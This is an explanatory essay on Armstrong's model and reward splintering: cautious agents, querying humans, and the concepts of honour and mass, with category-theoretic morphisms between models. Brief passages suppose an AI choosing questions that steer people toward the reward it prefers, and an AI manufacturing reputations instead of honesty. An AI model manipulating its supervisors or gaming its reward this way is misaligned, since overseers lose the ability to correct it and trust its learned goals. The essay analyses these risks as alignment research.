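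A rule against moving too far from what would have happened anyway can't handle both cases, because the sushi and the vase differ in what they mean to people. Armstrong suggested that an agent could learn some of this difference from what normally happens. People often eat the sushi they order, and they rarely put precious vases on unsafe conveyor belts.

He expected such an agent to be far too conservative at first. For example, a superhumanly good surgeon might deliberately hurt its patients to keep their pain after an operation at the usual level. The second stage of the project was to reduce this conservatism while keeping as much protection against side effects as possible. The surgeon example shows why observation alone won't be enough, since pain after surgery is as typical as eating sushi.

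### Caution and questions

Once an AI has detected that its reward has splintered, Armstrong proposed two main responses. It can act cautiously or ask for more information.

A cautious AI might maximise something close to the minimum of its candidate rewards. Suppose good service scores only (0.4, 0.4), and the other two policies still score (1, 0) and (0, 1). An AI that maximises the average chooses one of the extreme policies, because they average 0.5. If it maximises the minimum instead, it chooses good service, whose lowest score is 0.4 rather than 0. Armstrong recommended a smooth minimum, which gives most of the weight to the lowest score but some to the others. He wanted the AI to start more cautious than necessary, and to adjust as it learned how easily leaving something out can damage human values.

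The idea resembles Inverse Reward Design, a method that treats the reward in training as evidence about a true reward and optimises for the worst case among the possibilities. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this comparison in a reply to Armstrong's laser project and added that at least one attempt to scale up the method had proved difficult. Optimising for the worst case also becomes less useful as the number of candidates grows. With a million rules about which constant features are essential, almost anything new will score zero under at least one of them.

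Other designs for cautious agents use a fixed setting. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter designed an agent that is reluctant to cause unprecedented events, with a parameter β between 0 and 1 that controls its pessimism. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting, and Cohen thought it would be less likely to earn more reward than a human could. Armstrong objected that such parameters don't show when caution is necessary. An AI that measured splintering could work normally while its candidates agreed and become more careful as they diverged. But if its only candidates were clicks and smiles, it would take no special care over the policy of paralysing faces.

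Asking people is more informative. The best question is about a case where candidates disagree, when those candidates fit well but are hard to satisfy together. Asking about a visitor who smiled but left without answering the survey would separate the two rules, while asking about one who smiled and clicked "happy" would reveal little.

People's answers also depend on how the AI words its question. *Value generalisation 2* uses the story that Plato defined a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes responded by holding up a plucked chicken. If people were told only that Diogenes was gripping a small, pale fellow by the neck and arguing that he was too stupid to be human, most would conclude that the fellow was human. That description doesn't mention that the fellow is a chicken, and people can't correct the AI's concept if its question leaves out the feature that matters.

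Armstrong tried this wording on Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, and it also answered that the fellow was human. A reader objected that the model had only a few words as evidence, whereas the people around Diogenes could see a chicken. This is a fair criticism of the trial as a way to compare people with language models. It also supports Armstrong's point about questions, because a supervisor who has only the AI's summary is in the same position as the model.

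A capable AI may be able to predict how people would answer each question it could ask. If one question would lead them to endorse smiles and another would lead them to endorse clicks, the AI can effectively choose its own reward, with their approval, by choosing which question to ask. Armstrong's remedy was to give the AI examples of questions and answers, labelled as manipulative or not, and have it prefer questions that resemble the non-manipulative ones. The AI could also check its understanding of manipulation by proposing more examples for people to label.

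The remedy fails once the AI can predict and influence those labels too. At that point, several questions may all count as honest yet lead to incompatible rewards, and Armstrong concluded that people would have nothing left to teach the AI. It would have to use its own judgement to complete its reward and its standard for manipulation, perhaps with an extra layer of caution. He thought this layer might be necessary because an AI that models human caution will probably underestimate how much caution it needs.

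The proposal is least satisfactory at the point where supervision ends, because the AI is then at its most powerful and the final result depends on what it learned from earlier answers. If those answers never covered a particular constant feature, such as being biological, the AI has to decide for itself whether the feature matters.

### Steven Byrnes's doubts

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like the human brain, had trouble fitting Armstrong's scheme to the kind of learning agent he expects. In a comment on *Reward splintering for AI design*, he explained that the agent's features would apply to a situation to some degree between 0 and 1, and that none would correspond exactly to the reward. Each feature would become more or less desirable depending on how well it had correlated with reward, and the agent would try to bring about desirable things rather than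 maximise the reward itself.

In such an agent, a new situation might match a desirable feature by 84% and an undesirable one by 52%. Byrnes saw some similarity to splintering but didn't think it was the same phenomenon, since such mixed cases can occur even if the surroundings haven't changed. The agent also has no short list of exact rules to compare. He didn't see how to apply Armstrong's ideas more faithfully to this kind of algorithm.

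The agent can be cautious by giving extra weight to the bad features. If the desirable and undesirable features in his example count equally, the situation scores 0.84 − 0.52 = 0.32. If bad features count double, it scores 0.84 − 1.04 = −0.20, and the agent avoids it. The agent can also take advice into account. After a person approves of this specific situation, it matches a new desirable feature by 100%, which can outweigh everything else. But the score doesn't distinguish a situation with known good and bad sides from one whose value nobody has decided, where further advice would help much more.

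Byrnes suggested giving the algorithm that chooses the questions different desires from the one that makes the other decisions, to delay the point at which advice fails. An algorithm with no preference between clicks and smiles has no reason to steer people towards either answer. He thought the AI would ultimately also need some kind of corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct it.

Byrnes was more optimistic about detecting an unclear case than about handling one. An agent that always stops when it's uncertain may do nothing useful, and its programmers would then be tempted to make it less cautious until it was useful. If a simple monitoring program asks for help instead, people may be unable to understand what the agent was thinking about. If the agent itself decides when to ask, its concept of asking properly can also break down in new situations, for example when its supervisor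 is drunk or confused. Byrnes sent Armstrong a draft of this analysis, and Armstrong replied that he had a great answer but couldn't make it public yet. When a reader of *Value generalisation 2* asked in 2026 what the research would look like in practice, Armstrong again declined to give all the details.

In *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, Byrnes considers a circuit that detects when an AI is confused. It could flag model splintering, but it would also respond to a harmless misunderstanding about how proteins move, and Byrnes is unsure what should happen after it detects confusion. He suggests that it might monitor only a few safety-critical entries in the AI's model, such as "corrections from my supervisor" and "my own programming". It would then ignore confusion about proteins, but it would also miss confusion about whether robots can be happy, unless the designers had already included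 happiness among the monitored entries.

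## Honour: a concept that divides inside familiar cases

Armstrong wrote that honour has already splintered, gender is splintering now, and happiness probably will. Most of the problem cases for happiness involve robots and altered minds that nobody has built yet. For honour, he asked readers to imagine that the ancient Greeks had built an AI from the Antikythera mechanism (a geared astronomical calculator) and an early steam engine, and that Homer had told it to increase people's honour.

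It is hard to say what Homer would have meant by honour. Armstrong lists several things that have been called honour, including reputation, personal integrity, chastity, a right to precedence, vengeance and credibility. Yet he thought most people in an honour culture would have felt sure that it was one well-defined thing, perhaps even a concrete object. In *Honour*, his 2020 entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Dan Demetriou separates four conceptions: prestige, the ethos of societies that answer insults with swift violence, the ethos of respectful contests between equals, and *honestas*, which covers integrity, duty and selflessness. Homer's hero Achilles does badly by the standard of *honestas*.

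The conceptions of honour also differ in what an AI could achieve. It could in principle make everyone more honest, but it can't raise one person's rank without lowering someone else's, because prestige is zero-sum, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Armstrong mentioned a definition that would fit any society, "behaves according to the implicit expectations of their society", but said it only illustrates how much honour depends on time and place.

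### A fraud with a good name

Suppose a coarse model of a town has one feature, "honourable", and gives a reward of 1 for each honourable man. The townspeople judge a man by his reputation, because that is all they can observe. The refined model splits "honourable" into reputation and integrity. Strangers have no reputation in the town, so that feature is undefined for them.

| Refined environment | Men in 100 | Value of q | Reward a good name | Reward integrity |
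|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good name, integrity | 72 | honourable | 1 | 1 |
| Good name, fraud | 8 | honourable | 1 | 0 |
| Bad name, integrity | 1 | not honourable | 0 | 1 |
| Bad name, fraud | 9 | not honourable | 0 | 0 |
| No name, integrity | 7 | none | 0 | 1 |
| No name, fraud | 3 | none | 0 | 0 |

The fibre of "honourable" has two members, a man of integrity and a fraud, both with good reputations. Both are matched environments, so every exact refactoring gives both the old reward of 1. The same condition keeps the reward for an honest man slandered by his neighbours at 0. Most people would lower the fraud's reward and raise the slandered man's.

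Armstrong would presumably want to change them too. He told AXRP that if an AI's model of the world changes while its goals stay "naively defined in the way they were originally defined", the result will go badly wrong. But his exact condition allows a goal to change only in cases that the old model did not settle.

### Whether the old verdict was right

On one reading of the town's records, the old reward was correct and integrity is irrelevant to it. Honour meant public standing, which the fraud has. The refined model adds a fact about his integrity, but this has no more bearing on his honour than whether he is left-handed. If so, the formal condition gives the right answer.

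The other reading is that the townspeople praised the fraud because they thought he was honest. They rewarded him without knowing the truth, and they should revise that judgment once they learn it.

How the town treats frauds who are caught is good evidence about which reading fits. If a man loses his good name as soon as his neighbours learn that he cheats, they were using it as a sign of his integrity, and if he keeps it, they weren't. Both kinds of society have existed. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in some cultures of honour, stealing a rival's cattle or seducing his women counts as an honourable coup, so the thief has no need to hide it.

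Appearances could also outweigh the conduct they were supposed to reflect. In Livy's history of Rome, the noblewoman Lucretia holds out against her attacker when he threatens to murder her, but gives in when he threatens to have her publicly disgraced as unchaste. Armstrong warned against the kind of answer a modern reader may give here, that honour "really" meant integrity and the Romans were confused. He wanted readers to look for the best way Homer could have extended his own concepts, rather than tell him to drop them for ours, which will splinter too.

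### Two ways to loosen the condition

A natural refactoring need only approximate the old reward, so whether "reward integrity" qualifies depends on how often it disagrees with the old standard. It disagrees for 8 frauds and 1 slandered man out of 90 matched cases, an average error of 0.1, so it fails if the limit is 0.05. If only 2 of the 80 men with good names were frauds, the error would be 3 in 90, or about 0.03, and the rule would pass. The approximate condition therefore works backwards, letting the townspeople correct their verdicts when few are wrong and stopping them when many are.

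A looser limit on average error helps somewhat. If 0.1 is acceptable, "reward a good name" and "reward integrity" both count as natural refactorings. They disagree about 16 of the 100 men, so with a margin of, say, 0.1, the reward splinters and the AI has grounds to ask about the fraud instead of paying him automatically.

The same limit also admits rules that nobody has reason to consider. Suppose 8 of the men with good names are left-handed. "Reward a good name unless the man is left-handed" then has an average error of about 0.09, so it fits the old verdicts slightly better than "reward integrity" does, and it is about as short. Whether a rule passes an error limit depends only on how far it departs from the old reward, so the limit can't separate corrections from prejudices. Limiting the worst-case error instead of the average is no better, because the fraud's reward falls from 1 to 0,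 the whole range of the scale, and a limit that allowed this would allow anything.

The alternative is to remove the fraud and the slandered man from E∗₀. The map q still reaches "honourable" through the honest men with good names and "not honourable" through the frauds with bad ones. Both "reward a good name" and "reward integrity" fit all 81 remaining cases exactly, but they assign the fraud different rewards, so the AI should ask.

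This is tidier than loosening the limit, but the townspeople met the fraud and called him honourable, so he is an old case. If we may remove cases because we dislike the verdict, any rule that gets at least one member of each fibre right can satisfy the condition. For example, we could keep the frauds and remove the honest men. The map would still reach both coarse environments, and "reward frauds who get away with it" would be an exact refactoring.

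### What could justify a revision

Either repair therefore needs a reason from outside the triple (F, E, Q). *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests two sources. One is the reason people valued the concept in the first place. If smiles no longer accompany inner feelings, for instance, Armstrong would keep the feelings, since people clearly value happiness as an inner state. The other is people's meta-preferences, or preferences about how to extend their preferences. His examples are consistency, respect for the individual, conservatism, simplicity and analogy with other values.

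A merchant might esteem honourable men because he can lend them money without a contract. His good opinion of the fraud depended on a belief that the fraud would repay him, and the refined model shows that this belief was false. A workable principle is that an old verdict should give way if it depended on a factual belief that turned out to be wrong. This principle lets us remove the fraud from the matched cases, but not the honest men. It also doesn't support the rule about left-handed men, because the merchant never relied on anybody being right-handed.

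The principle can also favour the old verdict. Suppose the merchant only wanted a guarantor whose name other merchants would accept. The fraud then fully meets that goal until someone exposes him. Learning about his character changes the merchant's estimate of how long others will accept the name, but it doesn't change the goal.

Meta-preferences are less decisive because they can conflict. A preference for consistency is a reason to lower the fraud's reward if the town already shuns the cheats it knows about, while a conservative preference is a reason to leave settled verdicts alone. People sometimes keep a uniform verdict even when they know the cases differ in a relevant way. Nearly everyone accepts that some 21-year-olds manage money badly, and the law still treats them all as adults. Armstrong suggested that more precise psychological measurement might eventually split "maturity" into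 many parts, with different degrees of freedom in different areas of a person's life. A society with those measurements could still decide that one age for everyone is simpler and more respectful.

### Shah's account of splintering and Armstrong's

The fraud also shows that the word "splintering" is ambiguous. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, described splintering as one environment in the coarse model corresponding to many in the finer one. In his example, a litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure "splinters" into a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on.

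Armstrong counts this only as refinement, the label he gives in his slides to exactly this one-to-many relation. *Technical model refinement formalism* lists splintering separately, as the lack of a single natural extension.

Shah's account has the advantage of picking out the fraud, because it flags the fibre of "honourable", which now contains both the honest man and the fraud. But it also flags every other new distinction, including the one between awake and sleeping patients, so an AI that raised an alarm at each one would raise alarms constantly.

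Armstrong's definition is far more selective than the one-to-many relation, but it also identifies cases that the relation leaves out. The ventilated patient belongs to no fibre, so counting the members of fibres cannot identify him. In the town, the definition identifies the honest strangers, because "reward a good name" and "reward a good name, or integrity in a stranger" agree on every matched case but give the 7 honest strangers different rewards. Yet under the exact condition, it does not identify the fraud as a doubtful case. If the town had no strangers, so that every man had a name, the reward for honour would have one exact refactoring and would not splinter. This is odd, because Armstrong presented honour as a concept that has plainly splintered.

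In his historical examples, he seems to have meant something looser, the weakening of correlations. In middle-class Victorian England, he wrote, you could be almost certain that someone who wore dresses in public couldn't vote, and couldn't own property if she was married. By the 1960s people in Britain could still define two genders, at least roughly, but they could infer much less from a person's gender. By this measure, the concept of honour is fairly intact in a town where 90% of the men with good names are honest (72 of 80), and broken in a town where half of them are. The measure is useful for prediction, but it doesn't settle how to treat the frauds, of whom even the first town has eight.

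A reader of Armstrong's long post proposed a parallel with human feelings: surprise and confusion accompany refining a model, and feeling torn accompanies reward splintering. The parallel works well for the ventilated patient but fails for the fraud, because the merchant who discovers the truth is surprised and may then change his mind without feeling torn.

### A test for value-relevant splits

We can combine what the two accounts get right. A split between features is value-relevant if it meets at least one of these conditions:

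- **Disagreement on new cases.** Simple rules that fit the old verdicts, and differ in which side of the split they rely on, give different rewards to environments outside E∗₀ by more than the accepted margin.
- **Reasons within a fibre.** The people whose goal it is have a reason to value two members of the same fibre differently, such as a false belief behind the old verdict.

| Split | Disagreement on new cases | Reasons within a fibre | Value-relevant |
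|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat and brain activity | Yes, about ventilated patients | None needed | Yes |
| Awake and asleep | No | No | No |
| Oxygen and helium, if q sends both to one state | No | Yes, helium suffocates the patient | Yes |
| Reputation and integrity | Yes, about honest strangers | Yes, if the town relied on a good name as a sign of honesty | Yes |
| Left-handed and right-handed | No | No | No |

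An AI can check for disagreement on new cases by itself if it has a way to measure simplicity. To find reasons within a fibre, it needs information about people. It could show the merchant two men with equally good names, tell him that one of them cheats, and ask whether he would treat them alike and why. His reason matters because it extends to other cases. "He won't repay me" also applies to an honest borrower who is about to go bankrupt, while the AI learns very little from "I don't like him".

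The AI cannot ask about every pair in every fibre, so it should begin with fibres whose make-up its own actions could change. Armstrong's Greek AI could spread a flattering story about a cheat faster than it could make him honest, and either would raise the number of men with good names by one. If the reward treats the two results alike, the AI will produce frauds, and the 8 in the table will soon be far too low.

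### Unstated and unsettled preferences

Armstrong distinguished human preferences that are real but "not expressed in sufficient detail" from those that are "fundamentally underdefined". An AI needs more feedback when it encounters the first kind, but with the second it has to recognise that feedback won't be enough and find some way to resolve the ambiguity.

The merchant had never said that honourable men must be honest, because in his experience they were. If the AI asked him about the fraud, he would say so at once, and he would say the same next week if the question were worded differently, so one answer is enough to rule out "reward a good name" as his goal.

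Now suppose an insult obliges a man to fight a duel that he believes to be wrong. If he refuses, he keeps his integrity and loses his name. A townsman might call the refusal honourable when he hears about the man's conscience and shameful when he hears about the insult. If his answers divide evenly, 100 of them would estimate the proportion with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and 10,000 would reduce this to half a point. The AI would know very precisely that he is of two minds, and would be no closer to a rule. (If each townsman gave a steady answer but the answers differed from man to man, their preferences would be settled and in conflict. They would then need a vote or a bargain.)

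People can hold an unsettled preference very strongly. Armstrong's slides give the example of a Croatian communist in the 1980s who was also a Yugoslav nationalist. Such a person had a clear identity and might have made sacrifices for it. In the 1990s, the parts of that identity came into conflict. An interviewer who asked in 1985 which part should take priority would probably have got an answer, but the answer would have depended on the question, because nothing in the person's life had yet required a choice.

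For these cases, *Reward splintering for AI design* recommends applying people's meta-preferences as far as possible. If those are also ambiguous, the AI uses a conservative mix of the candidates, as it would with happiness. That is reasonable, though a mix can satisfy nobody when the choice allows no compromise, such as whether to fight a duel.

An unsettled preference still rules out many cases. Armstrong left some questions about happiness for people to decide, but he was confident that statues of happy people should not count. Similarly, the townsman who can't decide about the duel has no doubt that a man who pays someone else to fight it and then takes the credit is acting dishonourably.

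The boundary between unstated and unsettled preferences also moves. After a talk by Armstrong, Koen Holtman asked how an agent could find out that people have begun to divide the meaning of a moral word they have long used. Repeating old questions in new wording would reveal some of this, since answers that used to be steady would start to vary. But a townsman who answers twenty such questions about duels may form a firm opinion he didn't have before, and the AI will then have helped to form the preference it was trying to learn.

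## Mass in Newtonian and relativistic physics: linking models that disagree

The concept of mass has split too, although it looks much firmer than honour. Suppose two bodies, each with a mass of 1 kg at rest, fly apart in opposite directions, each at 0.6 times the speed of light. In Newtonian physics, their total mass is 2 kg. Relativity gives two totals. The rest masses (the masses the bodies would have if they were stopped) still add up to 2 kg, but the pair has an invariant mass of 2.5 kg, which includes the energy of the bodies' motion.

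For a system with total energy U and total momentum p, the invariant mass M follows from

M² = (U/c²)² − (p/c)²,

where c is the speed of light. The two momenta cancel here, so M is just U/c². A body of rest mass m moving at speed v has energy γmc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At 0.6c, γ is 1.25, so each body contributes 1.25 kg. If the bodies move at 30 metres per second instead, like cars on a motorway, the pair's invariant mass exceeds 2 kg by only about 10⁻¹⁴ kg.

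Suppose a program receives one point for each kilogram of total mass in a sealed container, and all its past cases involve slow objects. "Add up the rest masses" and "take the invariant mass" are both short rules that fit those cases, but they can give very different rewards in other cases.

| Contents of the container | Sum of rest masses (kg) | Invariant mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Two 1 kg bodies, 30 m/s each in opposite directions | 2 | 2.00000000000001 |
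| The same bodies at 0.6c each | 2 | 2.5 |
| One lump, after they collide head-on at 0.6c and stick | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Two equal pulses of light in opposite directions, 9 × 10¹⁶ joules in all | 0 | 1 |

In Newtonian physics, the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts, and collisions don't change it. In relativistic physics, the sum of rest masses is still additive, but it rises by half a kilogram in the collision even though nothing has entered the container. Invariant mass stays the same in the collision but isn't additive. A program that uses rest mass could therefore earn half a point by crashing the bodies together, while one that uses invariant mass would earn nothing.

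### What Newton's "mass" referred to

The philosopher Hartry Field raised a similar question about Newton's word "mass" in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). In relativity, the word could refer to a body's rest mass, also called proper mass, or to its relativistic mass, which is its momentum divided by its velocity. A body with a rest mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg when it moves at 0.6c.

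Newtonians believed that momentum equals mass times velocity, which is true of relativistic mass. They also believed that a body's mass is the same for every observer, which is true of rest mass. With velocity measured in the usual way, no quantity fits both beliefs. According to Michael Devitt's summary in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reference* (1998), Field concluded that there is no fact about which of the two quantities the Newtonians' word "mass" referred to, and that it partially referred to both.

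Many Newtonian statements about mass are still definitely true or false on Field's account. A 2 kg body at rest is more massive than a 1 kg body moving at 0.6c, whether "mass" means rest mass or relativistic mass. But a 1.1 kg body at rest has more rest mass than the moving body and less relativistic mass, so a Newtonian who called it "more massive" said something neither definitely true nor definitely false.

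In a later paper, *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field compared this with the word "heavier" before Newton. Nobody then distinguished mass from weight, and the two correlate almost perfectly on the Earth's surface. But an object on the Moon can have more mass than an object on Earth and weigh less, and the old use of "heavier" doesn't determine which object the word applies to.

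Field checks a statement in much the same way as one checks for reward splintering, by seeing whether the candidates agree. If he is right, reading Newton more closely won't reveal what "total mass" meant in an old goal. The person who set the goal may still have a reason to choose one candidate. A scrap dealer paying for iron wants the rest masses. An engineer pushing the sealed container needs its invariant mass, which determines how strongly the container resists.

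Other philosophers disputed the argument, including John Earman and Arthur Fine in *Against indeterminacy* (1977). One reply to Field is that Newton's mass was always rest mass. The law of momentum then still holds if we measure velocity as distance covered per second of the moving body's own time. For a body moving at 0.6c by the usual measure, this velocity is 0.75c. Multiplying it by the rest mass of 1 kg gives the same momentum as multiplying the relativistic mass of 1.25 kg by 0.6c.

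This works mathematically, but Newton had only one kind of time, so "velocity" now has two possible meanings as well. Field's later paper allows for this by treating indeterminacy as something several words can share. We can read "mass" as rest mass if we also change the meaning of "velocity", or we can keep the ordinary velocity and read "mass" as relativistic mass. An agent that inherits a goal containing both words should likewise choose their meanings together.

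The philosopher Steve Leeds granted that earlier theories contained indeterminate terms but denied that our own theories do. Field thought Leeds denied this because he took reference, for our own words, to be little more than the rule that "mass" refers to mass. Field replied that we already have reason to suspect that some current terms are indeterminate. Physicists generally expect the tensor fields in Einstein's theory of gravity to make no sense at very small scales, but still use them because they have no clear replacement.

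An agent could be suspicious in the same way. If it records where its model fails, it can treat the features involved as likely to divide, even before it has better ones, though it still wouldn't know how they would divide.

Rivat (2025), in *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer*, proposes judging whether a term refers by considering only the range where its theory is accurate. Near the Earth, for example, "gravity" can refer to a relation between distant massive bodies, even though general relativity replaces Newton's force with curved space-time. The range plays much the same role as E does in a generalised model. The proposal is less useful for choosing between rest mass and relativistic mass as the heir to Newtonian mass, because the two are hardest to tell apart where Newton's theory is accurate. At the Earth's orbital speed of 30 km per second, they differ by about 5 micrograms for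 a 1 kg body.

### Why a map is not enough

The refinement map q assigns each refined environment at most one coarse environment. This works when the new model only adds detail, but relativity also removes distinctions that Newtonian physics makes. If lightning strikes two places far apart at nearly the same moment, Newtonian physics has three possible environments: one strike came first, the other did, or they were simultaneous. In relativity, the order can depend on the observer, so a single relativistic environment corresponds to all three, but q can map it to only one of them.

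The map must also reach every environment in E. Anyone who trusted Newton's theory in 1900 would have included in E a collision at 0.6c that leaves a lump of exactly 2 kg. According to relativity, this never happens. We can avoid the problem by limiting E to slow bodies, but only because we now know where Newton's theory goes wrong.

Armstrong's 2021 post *Generalised models as a category* replaces the map with a relation r, a list of links between environments. An environment may have one link, several or none. The relativistic description of the lightning can therefore have links to all three Newtonian ones. This deals with the problem of lost distinctions, but handling the impossible lump requires a further change to the definitions.

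### Conditions on the links

For a set A of coarse environments, let r(A) be all the refined environments linked to at least one member of A. For a set B of refined environments, let r⁻¹(B) be all the coarse environments linked to at least one member of B. The relation is a morphism, the category theorist's word for an acceptable connection between two objects, if it meets two conditions for every A and B:

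- No loss: Q(A) ≤ Q∗(r(A)).
- No gain: Q∗(B) ≤ Q(r⁻¹(B)).

If the distributions are partial, both sides may instead be undefined. Armstrong described probability as flowing along the links. All the probability leaving A must arrive in r(A), which may also receive some from elsewhere. The no-gain condition applies the same requirement in the opposite direction.

Suppose the factory's coarse model gives rubes a probability of 0.4 and bleggs 0.6. The refined model gives palladium rubes 0.39, vanadium rubes 0.01 and bleggs 0.6. We link "rube" to both kinds of rube and "blegg" to "blegg".

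| Set | Its probability | Probability of everything linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Rubes in the coarse model | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Bleggs in the coarse model | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Palladium rubes | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Vanadium rubes | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Both kinds of rube | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Bleggs in the refined model | 0.60 | 0.60 |

No set has a higher probability than the set of everything linked to it. This also holds for sets that mix rubes and bleggs, because no link runs between the two groups and we can add the rows. The relation is therefore a morphism.

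If the rubes' total rises to 0.45, with palladium rubes at 0.44, vanadium rubes at 0.01 and bleggs at 0.55, the refined rubes link back to coarse rubes with a probability of only 0.40, which breaks the no-gain condition. The coarse bleggs have a probability of 0.60 but link to refined bleggs with a probability of only 0.55, which breaks the no-loss condition.

When both distributions add up to 1, the two conditions always stand or fall together. To derive no gain from no loss, take any B, and let A be all the coarse environments with no link to B. Then r(A) lies entirely outside B, so

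1 − Q(r⁻¹(B)) = Q(A) ≤ Q∗(r(A)) ≤ 1 − Q∗(B),

which rearranges to Q∗(B) ≤ Q(r⁻¹(B)). The same argument works in reverse. The conditions are different only because Armstrong let the total weight of a model be something other than 1.

Morphisms can also be chained. If r is a morphism from one model to a second, and p is a morphism from the second to a third, then the probability of A is at most that of r(A), which is at most that of p(r(A)). The combined relation therefore meets the no-loss condition, and a similar argument shows that it meets the no-gain condition. This is most of what is required for the models to form a category.

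### Sets that keep their probability

A set A is stable if following the links forward and then back returns exactly A, so that r⁻¹(r(A)) = A. Applying one condition and then the other gives

Q(A) ≤ Q∗(r(A)) ≤ Q(r⁻¹(r(A))) = Q(A).

The first and last terms are equal, so all the terms are equal, and Q∗(r(A)) = Q(A). A morphism therefore preserves the probability of every stable set.

The coarse set of rubes is stable, so the shares of the two kinds of rube must add up to exactly 0.4. The set "palladium rubes" is not stable, because following its links back to "rube" and forward again brings in the vanadium rubes. The palladium and vanadium shares could be 0.39 and 0.01, or the reverse, and the relation would still be a morphism, so the conditions can't be used to tell whether a split inside a fibre matters.

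Overlapping links preserve less. Suppose vanadium rubes look purplish, and workers using the old categories sometimes recorded them as bleggs. We then link "vanadium rube" to both "rube" and "blegg". The set of rubes is no longer stable, and the refined model may have palladium rubes at 0.35, vanadium rubes at 0.15 and bleggs at 0.50. Of the 0.15 for vanadium rubes, 0.05 comes from the old rubes and 0.10 from the old bleggs. No map in either direction could represent these links, because "rube" is linked to two new categories and "vanadium rube" is linked to two old ones.

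### Refinement in two steps

A refined model usually has better probabilities as well as more detail, so it will rarely satisfy both conditions. Armstrong therefore restated refinement with an auxiliary distribution, Q′. M∗ refines M if there is a model M′ = (F∗, E∗, Q′), with the new features and environments, such that a map from E∗ onto E is a morphism from M′ to M, and Q∗ is better than Q′ in some relevant sense. As before, the map need not be defined on all of E∗.

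In the hospital ward, the coarse model gives "alive" 0.9 and "dead" 0.1. Q′ could give 0.6 to patients who are awake, 0.3 to those asleep and 0.1 to the dead. It must give the ventilated patients zero, because probability comes only through links to the old model and they have none. Replacing Q′ with the observed shares of 0.54, 0.27, 0.09 and 0.10 is therefore an improvement.

A suitable Q′ nearly always exists. For any finite model and any map that reaches all of E, we can put each coarse environment's probability on one member of its fibre and give every other environment zero. This requirement therefore excludes almost nothing, and whether a model counts as a refinement still depends on the judgement that Q∗ is "better". The ventilated patients, who cause the reward to splinter, gain all their probability in the improvement step, which the morphism conditions don't cover.

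### The update that is not a morphism

Armstrong's post gives a probability update as an example of a morphism. An agent that learns a feature's value discards the environments where the feature has any other value, keeps the old weights for the rest, and links each remaining environment to itself. Dividing the weights by their new total would be optional, because they needn't add up to 1.

The example doesn't satisfy his own definition of a morphism. Suppose the agent learns that an object is a rube. The new model contains only "rube", with the same weight as before, 0.4, so the no-gain condition holds. But the old bleggs had a weight of 0.6 and now have no links, so the no-loss condition would require 0.6 ≤ 0. Rescaling the rube's weight to 1 violates the no-gain condition as well, because 1 is greater than 0.4. The update is a morphism only if the discarded environments already had a weight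 of zero, in which case the agent has learned nothing.

Armstrong repeated the example and the same two conditions in his slides. In later posts he fixed the problem without mentioning the mistake. In June 2021 he suggested calling a relation that satisfies only no loss a left-morphism, and one that satisfies only no gain a right-morphism. By these definitions, the unscaled update is a right-morphism. In a post on imperfect correspondences, he acknowledged that a restriction of this kind met none of his conditions, and defined updates by following the links backwards, from the new model to the old.

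One-sided morphisms also describe what happens when new cases are added. If we count patients instead of using probabilities, the old ward has 81 alive and 9 dead, and the refined ward has those 90 plus 10 on ventilators. All the old patients carry over, but the ventilated patients correspond to no one in the old ward. The relation is therefore a left-morphism, and it breaks the other condition because of the ventilated patients, whom the old goal didn't cover.

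The factory's routes give a similar result. Suppose half the objects are red. The route from C-training to CS-general through C-general links "red" to both red cubes and red eggs, so 0.5 goes to 0.25 + 0.25. This is a full morphism, so the route passes the test, even though it gives no warning about the reward. The direct route does give a warning, but it fails the test because it links "red" only to red cubes, which leaves 0.5 on one side and 0.25 on the other.

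Whether a condition breaks is still not a reliable sign of a problem with the agent's goals. An ordinary update breaks one of the conditions without changing what the agent wants, and a split that matters for values, such as the one between oxygen and helium, can leave both conditions intact.

### The underlying model

A full morphism lets us combine the two models into one. The combined model has the features of both, and its environments are the linked pairs (e, e∗), with a joint probability distribution over them. Adding up the probabilities of all pairs that contain a given e gives Q(e), and doing the same for e∗ gives Q∗(e∗). In the factory example, the pairs and their probabilities are "rube, palladium rube" at 0.39, "rube, vanadium rube" at 0.01 and "blegg, blegg" at 0.6. Armstrong interpreted the combined model as a single underlying reality of which the two models are different,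 consistent facets.

His proof starts with a joint distribution that gives each coarse environment the right total probability, though some refined environments may have too much and others too little. It then moves small amounts of probability along chains of links from the refined environments with too much to those with too little. The two conditions guarantee that a suitable chain exists as long as any mismatch remains.

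The joint distribution need not be unique. Suppose one model has only colour, with red and blue at 0.5 each, another has only shape, with cubes and eggs at 0.5 each, and r links every colour to every shape. The underlying model could contain only red cubes and blue eggs at 0.5 each, as in the factory's training environment, or all four combinations at 0.25 each, as in the general environment. The relation is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether "count red" and "count cubes" agree on every object or only on half of them.

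### Theories that contradict each other

Newtonian mechanics and relativity disagree at high speeds, where at least one of them is wrong, so they can't be consistent facets of the same thing. Armstrong noted in *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism* (2021) that even the ideal gas law and a model of bouncing atoms don't satisfy the full conditions, because the law is only an approximation.

He therefore weakened the requirement for conflicting theories. Every environment with positive probability must be linked to at least one such environment in the other model, but the probabilities needn't match. The mismatch, L(r), is the smallest total absolute change to the two distributions, summed over all environments, that would make r a full morphism. It is zero exactly when r is already a full morphism. Under the weaker requirement, the mismatch over two successive changes of model is at most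 the sum of their separate mismatches.

For the factory model with too many rubes, we can change the coarse probabilities from 0.40 and 0.60 to 0.45 and 0.55. The absolute changes add up to 0.1, and no smaller adjustment works, so L is 0.1.

An underlying model still exists, but it can't match both theories. A parameter α between 0 and 1 sets how much of the error falls on each. At α = 0, the underlying model agrees with the old theory and treats the new one as an approximation. At α = 1, it agrees with the new theory. At α = 0.5, it would put the rubes at 0.425, halfway between the two theories' values. The mathematics works for any α, so it can't determine which theory to trust. For Newton and Einstein, experiments favor relativity, so α should be close to 1.

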